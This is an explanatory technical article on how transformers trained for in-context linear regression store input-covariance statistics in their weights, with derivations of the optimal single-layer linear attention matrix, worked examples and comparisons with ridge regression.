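# Statistical shortcuts in transformers trained for in-context learning, and why they fail on shifted data

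## What is a statistical shortcut in in-context learning?

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to solve a new problem from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A language model that receives the pairs "maison → house" and "chat → cat", followed by "chien", will usually produce "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) use this example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* and note that it is hard to tell whether the model has learned the task from the prompt or retrieved one it already knew from training. They therefore trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on small numerical problems whose properties they fully controlled, and linear regression became the usual choice of problem.

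A prompt of this kind might hold three input-label pairs and a query:

(1, 0) → 3,  (0, 1) → −1,  (2, 1) → 5,  (1, 2) → ?

A hidden weight vector w = (3, −1) makes each label three times the first number minus the second. The correct answer for the query is 1. The next prompt has a different w, so the examples in this one no longer help.

A statistical shortcut is a property of the training data that a model stores in its weights and uses in place of a computation on the prompt. During training, w changes from prompt to prompt, but other properties, such as how widely the inputs spread, stay the same, and the model can store these in its weights. Its predictions stay accurate while those properties hold, but can go badly wrong when they change, even though the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer.

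### The regression testbed

In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) give each prompt its own task, a weight vector w drawn from N(0, ψ²I). Its d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance ψ² (the prior variance). Each input x is drawn from N(0, H), where the input covariance H is a d × d matrix that gives the variance of each input coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Each label is w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Training prompts hold N examples and test prompts hold M. The signal-to-noise ratio is ψ² tr(H)/σ², where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

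Each training step draws a task w and some inputs, computes the labels, compares the model's prediction for the query with the true label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Because w is drawn anew for each prompt, the weights cannot store the right one in advance. They can encode H, ψ² and σ², which stay the same throughout training.

Statistics has long had its own methods for the problem inside the prompt. Write the M inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a column y. Least squares picks the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples:

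$$\hat w_{LS} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

(With fewer examples than dimensions the inverse does not exist, and the convention is to take the shortest w that fits.) Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for long weight vectors, which gives

$$\hat w_{ridge} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In one dimension, with a single example x = 2 and y = 3, least squares estimates a weight of 1.5, while ridge with λ = 1 estimates 6/5 = 1.2. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which makes sense if the label is noisy and large weights are rare.

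How hard it should pull follows from Bayes' rule. Given the examples, the probability density of w is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\psi^2}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm of this density and multiplying by −2σ² gives, up to a constant, ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/ψ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/ψ². The ridge solution is therefore the peak of the density, which is also its mean because the density is Gaussian in w. The mean is the guess with the lowest expected squared error, so ridge regression with this penalty is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest possible average error when tasks come from a known distribution. As the noise goes to zero, the penalty vanishes and ridge becomes least squares.

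Neither formula contains the input covariance H. Both methods get their information about the inputs from XᵀX, which is computed from the prompt. The only number an optimal predictor needs from the training distribution is σ²/ψ², so if a trained model also stores H, it is storing something that optimal prediction does not require.

### One layer of linear attention

The demand comes from the architecture. In an attention layer each position in a sequence gathers information from the others, weighted by matching scores between them. Standard layers pass the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. Linear attention leaves the softmax out, so that the output has an explicit formula. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, arrange the prompt as a matrix with one column per example, labels in the bottom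 row, and a zero where the query's label would go:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_M & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_M & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer then computes

$$f(E) = E + W^{PV} E \cdot \frac{E^\top W^{KQ} E}{M}$$

where training sets the two matrices W^{PV} and W^{KQ}. (An ordinary layer has four such matrices; Zhang and colleagues merge them in pairs.) The bottom-right entry of the result is the prediction. The product EEᵀ, which appears when one multiplies this out, holds the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ in its bottom row. In the solution that Zhang and colleagues derive, most blocks of the two W matrices are zero, and what remains is short:

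$$\hat y = x_q^\top \, G \left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i \right)$$

The d × d matrix G is all that the layer keeps from training. Wu and colleagues start directly from this form and describe it as one step of gradient descent from w = 0 on the prompt's squared error, with a matrix as the step size.

Ridge regression, written the same way, is

$$\hat y = x_q^\top \left( \frac{X^\top X}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\psi^2 M} I \right)^{-1} \left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i \right)$$

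Ridge regression and the trained layer differ only in the middle matrix, which ridge computes from each prompt and the layer replaces with G, a matrix fixed after training. As a prompt grows, the average of the yᵢxᵢ approaches Hw, so recovering w requires multiplying by H⁻¹. The trained layer multiplies by G instead, which is close to H⁻¹ when the training prompts are long. Using this stored matrix rather than computing one from the prompt is the simplest form of the statistical shortcut.

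Ridge regression also carries a number over from training, namely σ²/ψ². Because the penalty is multiplied by 1/M, a wrong value hardly matters when the prompt contains enough examples. But adding examples doesn't correct for a wrong G. If the test inputs have covariance H′, the prediction approaches x_qᵀGH′w as the number of examples grows, so the error from G remains.

### Equal errors, different algorithms

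Garg and colleagues trained a much larger model, a 12-layer GPT-2-type transformer with softmax attention and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it on 32 million prompts with 20-dimensional inputs, covariance H = I and noiseless labels. On new prompts of the same kind, its error was comparable to that of least squares at every prompt length they examined. Scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares reaches exactly 0 at 20 examples, where there are as many equations as unknowns. Averaging the yᵢxᵢ, as a linear attention layer does when G is the identity, gave far larger errors.

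Garg and colleagues also checked whether the model could be recalling tasks from training. The best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2, while the model's error was 0.0006 with 40 examples. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors had an error about as low, although the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5. They conclude that the model encodes an algorithm for linear regression, which seems right on this evidence. However, equal errors on familiar data cannot show which algorithm it is.

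A toy case shows why. Take one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 and two rules for estimating w:

- Rule A divides the sum of the xᵢyᵢ by the sum of the xᵢ². This is least squares.
- Rule B divides the sum of the xᵢyᵢ by the number of examples.

On long prompts, both rules return very nearly w, because the average of xᵢ² is close to 1. If every input is tripled and the labels change accordingly, Rule A still returns w, but Rule B returns 9w. Rule B works only when the input variance is 1, which no long prompt with that variance could reveal. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to their trained layer. Rescaling the inputs affects the layer but not least squares, so the layer runs a different algorithm, even if the two behave alike on familiar data.

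Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) define two kinds of in-context learning in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. A model has in-distribution in-context learning if its error stays below a small tolerance for tasks, examples and queries drawn as in training. It has distribution-independent in-context learning if the same holds for any function in the class, any query, and any set of examples that uniquely determines the function. Least squares meets this second definition for linear functions. The transformers that Naim and colleagues trained on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 had near-zero error when the test data matched the training distribution. This result establishes in-distribution learning but does not show whether the models have distribution-independent learning.

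Part of the case for "transformers run least squares" rests on constructions rather than measurements. Researchers have shown that one can choose a transformer's weights so that it performs gradient descent, which proves that a transformer can express this algorithm. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that a model that can express a general algorithm may still fail to learn it from data, and that results for simplified layers may not carry over to standard transformers. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) rejects the claim that transformers run least squares.

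The size of the errors that remain on familiar data also hints at a shortcut. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' mean squared error levels off near 10⁻⁵ even when the examples fully determine the answer, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same models had difficulty learning to multiply numbers element by element with any precision, so a correct algorithm with imprecise arithmetic might level off too. Testing on data unlike the training data is a better way to detect a shortcut.

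### Where the phrase comes from

The term "statistical shortcut" was first used in this literature as praise. In section 5 of their 2023 paper, Wu and colleagues compare the trained layer with optimally tuned ridge regression and stress that the two are different estimators. They then prove that the layer's average error can still come close to the optimum, provided that test prompts are about as long as training prompts and the signal-to-noise ratio is not too high. They therefore call the layer a good "statistical shortcut" to the Bayes-optimal estimator, since it performs nearly as well with less computation.

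Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained full transformers to predict both a label and the uncertainty of that prediction in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*. The transformers were close to Bayes-optimal on data like the training data. When the researchers moved the noise level well outside its training range, the transformers departed from the Bayes-optimal predictor, which started with the same wrong assumption about the noise but corrected it as it saw more examples. In section 4.1, the researchers suggest statistical shortcuts as a possible reason: transformers can encode the covariance matrix in their parameters, which helps on data like the training data but can hurt on other data.

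The experiment shows that a full transformer can match the optimum on familiar data without behaving like the optimal predictor in general. It does not show that the transformer stores the input covariance, because the test changed the noise and left the covariance unchanged. That explanation relies on proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which concern a single layer of linear attention. Liu and colleagues accordingly say only that the trained transformer "may" take such shortcuts.

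They also distinguish in-context learning from in-weight learning, where a model answers from what it memorised in training, without using the prompt's examples. A statistical shortcut combines the two. The layer described above extracts w from the prompt, and only its correction for the spread of the inputs is memorised.

### Misleading features inside the prompt

Machine-learning researchers more often use "shortcut" to mean a feature that correlates with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, a classifier can score well at telling cows from camels by using the ground in the picture, because cows stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, study this problem for in-context learners, using bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds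 against land. They trained a transformer on sequences of labelled images and tested it on queries where the background no longer correlated with the label.

The transformer had two separate faults. First, it made almost no use of the examples in its prompt. Its accuracy on the hardest group of images was essentially the same with 512 examples as with 2, because the mapping from image to label never changed in training and the weights could store it. Harutyunyan and colleagues mostly fixed this by shuffling the coordinates of the image representations differently in each sequence. Second, even after this change, accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on the hard groups than on the easy ones, because the background still correlated with the label within the prompt.

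The regression testbed has no equivalent of the background, because the labels depend on the inputs in the same way for the examples and the query, and no coordinate is a misleading cue. The two kinds of shortcut also need different fixes. Better-chosen examples can break the link between background and label because that link is in the prompt, but they can't change the stored matrix G, which is in the weights.

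### Kinds of shift

Whether a statistical shortcut does harm depends on what changes between training and test. Garg and colleagues tested their transformer under several such changes, which Zhang and colleagues sort into three kinds.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the inputs, between training and test | Covariance H in training, H′ at test |
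| Task shift | The distribution of weight vectors or of label noise, between training and test | Noiseless labels in training, noisy ones at test |
| Query shift | The distribution of the query, compared with the inputs in its own prompt | Examples with only positive coordinates, a query with negative ones |

Liu and colleagues add length shift, where test prompts are longer or shorter than training prompts (M ≠ N).

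Covariate shift has a different meaning here than in ordinary machine learning, where it means that the inputs a method learned from differ from the inputs it must predict on. For the small regression inside a prompt, that is query shift. Here, covariate shift means that the inputs in the millions of prompts used to train the weights differ from those in the test prompts. This can give the wrong covariance only to a predictor that carries over information from earlier prompts, so it cannot affect least squares, which fits each prompt separately.

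## What does a trained attention layer store in its weights?

One layer of linear attention retains only the matrix G from training. For Gaussian data, an exact formula gives the G with the lowest average error. The formula combines the input covariance H with the noise level, the spread of the tasks and the length of the training prompts. Researchers first studied the question using a simpler layer whose weights they chose by hand.

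### A gradient step built by hand

Gradient descent fits a weight vector w by moving it repeatedly against the gradient of the squared error. For a prompt with M examples, the error and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives

$$w_1 = \eta\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right)$$

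and the prediction for the query is x_q·w₁. This is the attention layer's formula with G = ηI.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit set of weights that carries out this step. The query and key matrices, which compute the matching scores, keep the input part of each column and erase the label, so the score between example i and the query is xᵢ·x_q. The value matrix, which determines what each column contributes, keeps only the label. The layer therefore adds up the labels yᵢ, each weighted by xᵢ·x_q, and a final matrix multiplies the sum by η/M. The result is x_q·w₁, up to a minus sign that the read-out removes.

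Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer of this kind to see whether it would learn the constructed weights. Their tasks had noiseless labels, ten examples per prompt and ten-dimensional inputs, with each coordinate uniform between −1 and 1. They compared the layer with one step of gradient descent, with η tuned on 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the layer and the gradient step made nearly identical predictions. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. Comparing the weights directly gives better evidence than equal error alone.

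The construction needs each input to share a column with its label, but text doesn't reach a language model that way. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer model on sequences that alternate inputs and labels. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each position had begun to depend strongly on the next position. They take this as evidence that the first layer joins inputs to labels and the second does the regression. They could train this model only with a softmax in the first layer.

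A single number η was enough in these experiments because the input coordinates were independent and had the same variance. It isn't enough in general, because on a long prompt the step gives about ηHw, which usually points in a different direction from w. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to plain gradient descent.

The attention layer can do better if training can adjust a whole block of weights. Let W be the top-left d × d block of W^{KQ} and v the bottom-right entry of W^{PV}, with the other relevant entries at zero. Multiplying out the layer then gives G = vWᵀ. The step size is now a matrix, so each direction can have its own step length.

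The construction did not prove that training must find such weights, and it did not cover noisy labels. For noisy labels, von Oswald and colleagues speculated that training would encode the necessary regularisation in the attention weights. The formula for the best G confirms this for one layer.

### Deriving the best G

The derivation follows the proof of Theorem 3.1 by Wu and colleagues. For a training prompt of N examples from their regression testbed, let S = XᵀX/N be the covariance estimated from the prompt's own inputs, which equals H on average. Since y = Xw + ε, where ε is the column of label errors, the average of the yᵢxᵢ is Sw + Xᵀε/N. The query's label is x_q·w + ε_q, so the layer misses it by

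$$x_q^\top(GS - I)w + \frac{1}{N}x_q^\top G X^\top\varepsilon - \varepsilon_q$$

The next step is to square this and average over everything random. The task and the label errors are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish and three terms remain:

$$L(G) = \psi^2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H\,\mathbb{E}\big[(GS-I)(GS-I)^\top\big]\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(HGHG^\top\right) + \sigma^2$$

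The first term is the error in recovering w from clean labels. The second comes from noise in the examples. The third is noise in the query's own label, which no choice of G can reduce.

Expanding the first term gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(GS-I)(GS-I)^\top\big] = G\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]\,G^\top - GH - HG^\top + I$$

The only difficult part is the average of S², which involves products of four input coordinates. S² is a sum over all pairs of examples:

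$$S^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top x_j x_j^\top$$

In N(N − 1) of these pairs the two examples differ, so they are independent and the average is H². In the other N pairs an example meets itself, and for Gaussian inputs the average is 2H² + tr(H)H. (In one dimension, where H is a single variance h, this is the familiar E[x⁴] = 3h².) Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \frac{N+1}{N}H^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{N}H$$

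Substituting this into L(G) turns all the terms that are quadratic in G into tr(HGKGᵀ), where

$$K = \psi^2 H\left(\frac{N+1}{N}H + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{N}I\right)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to G is 2H(GK − ψ²H). Setting it to zero gives G = ψ²HK⁻¹, or

$$G = \left[\frac{N+1}{N}H + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{N}I\right]^{-1}$$

G is the only matrix that minimizes the loss. Using G + D raises the loss by tr(HDKDᵀ), which is positive for every non-zero D.

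Several groups found parts of this result at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues derived the case without label noise, as did Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*. Wu and colleagues, whose theorem adds the noise term σ²/ψ², credit both groups, and credit Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma with a similar result for inputs with identity covariance.

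### What the formula puts into G

When the training prompts are very long, the terms divided by N vanish and G becomes H⁻¹. Wu and colleagues describe the layer in this limit as taking a Newton step. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and on a squared error it reaches the minimum in one step. For the prompt's squared error that matrix is XᵀX/M, but the layer uses H instead.

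The terms divided by N make G smaller than H⁻¹. On a short prompt, the average of the yᵢxᵢ fluctuates from prompt to prompt, and a large G would amplify the fluctuations, so the best G produces an estimate that is somewhat too small. The extra H/N shrinks the estimate by about the same proportion in every direction. The multiple of the identity acts more like a ridge penalty, with the strongest shrinkage in the directions where the inputs vary least.

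That second term is larger than the penalty in ridge regression, which is σ²/ψ² divided by the number of examples. The attention layer adds tr(H) to the numerator, so it shrinks its estimates even when the labels contain no noise. This is because each label depends on every coordinate. With two coordinates, for example, the layer estimates w₁ by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ₁, but each yᵢ also contains w₂xᵢ₂. This contribution averages out on a long prompt, but on a short one it disturbs the estimate as label noise would. Ridge regression uses XᵀX to correct for the overlap between coordinates. The attention layer has no such correction, so the best it can do is treat the variation from all the coordinates as noise. Multiplying tr(H) + σ²/ψ² by ψ² gives ψ² tr(H) + σ², which is the total variance of a label.

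The shrinkage can be large. For Gaussian inputs with the variance, dimension and prompt length of the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, the formula gives a step size of 1.43, while H⁻¹ would give 3. (Their inputs were uniform, which moves the best value to about 1.5.)

It is common to say that the layer stores the input covariance, and the formula shows in what sense this is true. G has the same eigenvectors as H, so it records the directions in which the inputs vary most and least. Their actual variances are mixed up with the noise level and the prompt length. Take one-dimensional inputs and prompts of N = 8 examples. With input variance 1 and no noise, the formula gives

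$$G = \frac{1}{\tfrac{9}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{8}} = 0.8$$

With input variance 0.5 and σ²/ψ² = 5, it gives

$$G = \frac{1}{\tfrac{9}{8}\cdot 0.5 + \tfrac{5.5}{8}} = 0.8$$

Two quite different training distributions can produce the same number in the weights, so someone inspecting the trained layer could not recover H from G without also knowing N and σ²/ψ².

### A worked example

Let the inputs have covariance H = diag(2, 0.5), so that the first coordinate has four times the variance of the second, and leave out label noise. The trace of H is 2.5. For training prompts of N = 1,000 examples, the formula gives

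$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.002 + 0.0025 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5005 + 0.0025\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.499 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.988\end{pmatrix}$$

which is close to H⁻¹ = diag(0.5, 2).

For a long test prompt with the task w = (3, −1), the average of the yᵢxᵢ approaches Hw = (6, −0.5). Multiplying this average by G gives (2.993, −0.994) as the estimate of w, so for the query (1, 2) the layer predicts 1.005. The correct answer is 3 − 2 = 1.

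A single step size could not do this, because it would have to be 0.5 to turn 6 into 3 and 2 to turn −0.5 into −1.

The next table repeats the calculation for other training distributions, with the same task and query and a test prompt long enough that its average equals Hw.

| N | σ²/ψ² | Diagonal of G | Estimate of w | Prediction (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.392, 1.111 | (2.353, −0.556) | 1.242 |
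| 10 | 0 | 0.408, 1.250 | (2.449, −0.625) | 1.199 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.489, 1.887 | (2.934, −0.943) | 1.047 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.499, 1.988 | (2.993, −0.994) | 1.005 |

After training on noiseless prompts of ten examples, the layer underestimates the first weight by 18% and the second, whose input varies less, by 38%. This shrinkage suited the short training prompts, but it remains when test prompts are longer.

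### Whether training reaches this matrix

The derivation finds the best G, but training adjusts v and W, whose product is G, and this makes the loss non-convex. In one dimension, suppose the best product is 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both reach it, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of 1.56. If the loss were convex, every point between two minima would also be a minimum. Training could also stall where v and W are both zero, because the gradient is zero there even though the loss is far from its minimum.

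Zhang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that training can still succeed. They assume noiseless labels and tasks drawn from N(0, I), so that σ²/ψ² drops out of the formula. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the population loss, the average over infinitely many prompts. At the start, v equals a small positive number s, and W equals s times a positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues) whose squared entries sum to 1. All the other relevant weights are zero. A random matrix multiplied by its own transpose and rescaled will do for W. The starting scale must also satisfy

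$$s^2\,\sqrt{d}\;\lambda_{\max}(G^{-1}) < 2$$

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and G is the matrix from the formula. In the worked example with N = 1,000, this allows any s up to about 0.84. Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a global minimum, where the product of v and W equals G.

The proof begins by rewriting the prediction as a quadratic form. If u is a list of all the weights that affect the prediction, then ŷ = uᵀQu, where the matrix Q depends only on the prompt. Q has negative eigenvalues, which confirms that the problem is non-convex, but a quadratic form is simple enough for its training dynamics to have an explicit description. The blocks of weights that start at zero stay there, because their gradients contain odd powers of w, which average to zero. The remaining weights obey

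$$\frac{dW}{dt} = vH^2 - v^2G^{-1}HWH, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(H^2W^\top\right) - v\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(G^{-1}HWHW^\top\right)$$

If W stops changing while v is nonzero, the first equation gives vW = G. The remaining steps are to show that v stays away from zero and that training does not slow to a halt before vW reaches G.

A conserved quantity helps with both. Multiplying the first equation by Wᵀ and taking the trace gives the same expression as multiplying the second by v, so v² and the sum of the squared entries of W change at the same rate. They start equal, so they stay equal throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues call such weights balanced. The condition on s ensures that the loss starts below the value it has whenever v = 0. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so v never reaches zero, and a further calculation gives a positive lower bound for v.

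With v bounded away from zero, the loss satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality:

$$\|\nabla L\|^2 \ge \mu\,(L - L_{\min}), \qquad \mu > 0$$

This means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, so training cannot stall elsewhere. The distance from the minimum then shrinks at least as fast as e^{−μt}. The constant μ is small when the inputs vary very little in some direction, so for such inputs the theorem guarantees only slow convergence. Balance also determines which pair (v, W) training reaches among the many that have the right product.

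Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe the minimum of the loss for a single layer, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that training reaches it. Their proof relies on idealised assumptions, and they leave finite step sizes and other starting points to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues trained on finite batches of tasks with Adam, a standard method that takes finite steps, and still found the predicted weights, which suggests that the result doesn't depend closely on those details. But their inputs had equal variances, so the experiments could not show whether a layer learns a different step length for each direction.

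Wu and colleagues allow noisy labels and a finite number of training tasks, and prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent approaches the best G. But training in their model adjusts G directly, which makes the loss convex. So neither theorem covers noisy labels in a layer whose matrices are trained separately. The first proof probably extends to this case, because noise only changes the matrix G⁻¹ in the two equations above.

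### Tasks with a non-zero mean

So far the tasks have been centred on zero, so before seeing any examples the best guess for every label was zero. Suppose instead that w comes from N(w₀, ψ²I). The mean task w₀ is the same in every training prompt, so it is another statistic that the weights could store. The natural way to use it is to start the gradient step from w₀:

$$w_1 = w_0 + G\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - w_0\cdot x_i)\,x_i\right)$$

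Subtracting w₀·xᵢ from each label leaves a regression problem with the task w − w₀, which has mean zero and variance ψ² in each coordinate. This is the earlier problem, so the same G is optimal.

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues already allows for such a starting point, because its value matrix holds w₀ and subtracts w₀·xᵢ from each label. But it also requires the query's empty label slot to start at −w₀·x_q, and in Zhang and colleagues' prompt format that slot holds a zero. Something else has to supply w₀·x_q. The attention layer has no term of that form, because everything it adds to the slot passes through the product EEᵀ/M.

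In a standard transformer, each attention layer comes with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every column separately. The query's column contains x_q, so even a linear MLP can compute w₀·x_q and add it to the prediction. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) prove in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that linear attention alone has additional error when the mean task is not zero, while a block with a linear MLP can come close to the Bayes-optimal error. The best such block effectively performs one gradient step from a learned starting point.

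A layer that has only G can still make some use of the mean. Repeating the derivation for tasks with any second-moment matrix A = E[wwᵀ] gives

$$G = \left[\frac{N+1}{N}H + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(HA)+\sigma^2}{N}A^{-1}\right]^{-1}$$

When A = ψ²I, this is the earlier formula. If some coordinates of w vary more across tasks than others, A reflects this, and G shrinks the estimates of those coordinates less. If the tasks have mean w₀, then A = ψ²I + w₀w₀ᵀ, and G shrinks estimates less along w₀. But A is the same for w₀ and −w₀, so the layer can store the line on which the mean task lies but not which way the mean points along it.

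Suppose the inputs are 20-dimensional with H = I, ψ² = 1, the mean task w₀ has squared length 20, and training and test prompts each contain 40 noiseless examples. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 40, and always predicting w₀·x_q gives 20. The best layer with only G reaches about 11.0, while a gradient step from w₀ reaches 6.9. As training and test prompts grow longer, the last two errors go to zero because the examples then determine w without the mean.

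## Why does storing the covariance give nearly optimal error on familiar data?

The trained layer applies the fixed matrix G, whereas ridge regression inverts a matrix computed from the prompt. On familiar data, the layer is nearly as accurate as ridge regression if the labels are noisy enough and the test prompts are about as long as the training prompts. Without label noise, the layer can be far from optimal even on data exactly like its training data.

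### Why the layer stores H

Once the inputs are in the prompt, knowing H does not help estimate w. The testbed draws the task independently of the inputs, so the probability of the inputs is the same for every w and cancels in Bayes' rule. For example, with one-dimensional inputs, σ²/ψ² = 1 and a prompt containing the single example x = 2, y = 3, the Bayes-optimal estimate of w is 6/5 = 1.2, whether the input variance is 1, 4 or 100.

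The layer's answer depends on the variance of its training inputs. For prompts with one example and input variance h, the formula for G gives 1/(3h + 1). From the same example, the layer estimates w as 6/4 = 1.5 after training on inputs of variance 1, and as 6/13 ≈ 0.46 after training on inputs of variance 4.

This dependence arises because the layer cannot divide by anything it computes from the inputs. Linear attention only multiplies and adds the entries of the prompt and divides by M, but inverting XᵀX, even in one dimension, means dividing by the sum of the xᵢ². At best, the layer can rescale every prompt in the same way, and the best fixed rescaling depends on how widely the inputs spread on average. So H, unlike σ²/ψ², only makes up for a computation the layer cannot do.

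This substitution adds error only because the covariance of the prompt's inputs, S = XᵀX/M, varies from prompt to prompt. If S always equalled H, a fixed matrix could do exactly what ridge does.

### Label noise hides the difference

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of H, which are the variances of the inputs along its eigenvectors. Theorem 3.1 by Wu and colleagues includes the lowest error that the layer can reach when M = N. Without the noise in the query's own label, it is

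$$L(G) - \sigma^2 = \psi^2\sum_i \frac{a_i\lambda_i}{a_i+\lambda_i}, \qquad a_i = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sigma^2/\psi^2+\lambda_i}{N}$$

If S equaled H on a prompt, ridge's expected error would have the same form, with σ²/(ψ²N) in place of aᵢ. The layer's formula has an extra tr(H) + λᵢ because of the overlap between coordinates. This extra term makes little difference when the labels are very noisy, but it keeps the layer's error above zero when the labels have no noise.

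Take H = I, d = 20 and N = M = 40. Every λᵢ is 1 and tr(H) = 20. The normalised error is the error against the noiseless label divided by that label's variance, here 20ψ², so always predicting zero scores 1. Without label noise, a = 21/40 = 0.525 and the layer's normalised error is

$$\frac{0.525}{1.525} \approx 0.344$$

Least squares has 40 equations for 20 unknowns and makes no error.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, σ²/ψ² = tr(H) = 20. Then a = 41/40 = 1.025, and the layer's normalised error is 1.025/2.025 ≈ 0.506. The error of ridge regression depends on how S varies, which Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, work out for H = I in the limit of large dimension. Rearranged, their result says that the normalised error e of ridge solves

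$$e^2 + \left(\frac{M}{d} + \rho - 1\right)e - \rho = 0$$

where ρ is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. With M/d = 2 and ρ = 1, this becomes e² + 2e − 1 = 0, so e = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. The same calculation for other noise levels gives:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Layer | Ridge (large-dimension formula) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.344 | 0 | – |
| 100 | 0.346 | 0.010 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.084 | 4.3 |
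| 1 | 0.506 | 0.414 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.844 | 1.0 |

The ridge penalty explains the pattern. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues of S range from roughly 0.09 to 2.9, even though those of H are all 1. Without noise, least squares multiplies by the inverses of S's eigenvalues, which range from about 0.34 to 12, while the layer multiplies by 0.656 in every direction. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, ridge regression adds a penalty of 5 to each eigenvalue before inverting. Its multipliers range from about 0.13 to 0.20, so the layer's single multiplier of 0.153 approximates them all well.

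### The general result for prompts of similar length

Theorem 5.3 by Wu and colleagues extends the comparison to any H and to test prompts of a different length. It assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio is at most a constant. Write μ_M for σ²/(ψ²M) and μ_N for σ²/(ψ²N), and let ≍ mean "equal up to constant factors". The error of ridge above the label noise is then, on almost every prompt,

$$\psi^2\sum_i \min\{\mu_M, \lambda_i\}$$

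In directions where the inputs vary strongly, the examples determine the weight fairly well. Each such direction adds an error of ψ²μ_M = σ²/M, as is usual when estimating one number from M noisy measurements. In directions where the inputs vary less than μ_M, the examples give almost no information about the weight. Ridge then sets the weight close to zero, so the error is that direction's whole contribution to the label, ψ²λᵢ.

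The layer's average error above the label noise is

$$\asymp\; \psi^2\sum_i \min\{\mu_M, \lambda_i\} + \psi^2(\mu_M-\mu_N)^2\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\max\{\lambda_i,\mu_N\}^2\,\max\{\lambda_i,\mu_M\}}$$

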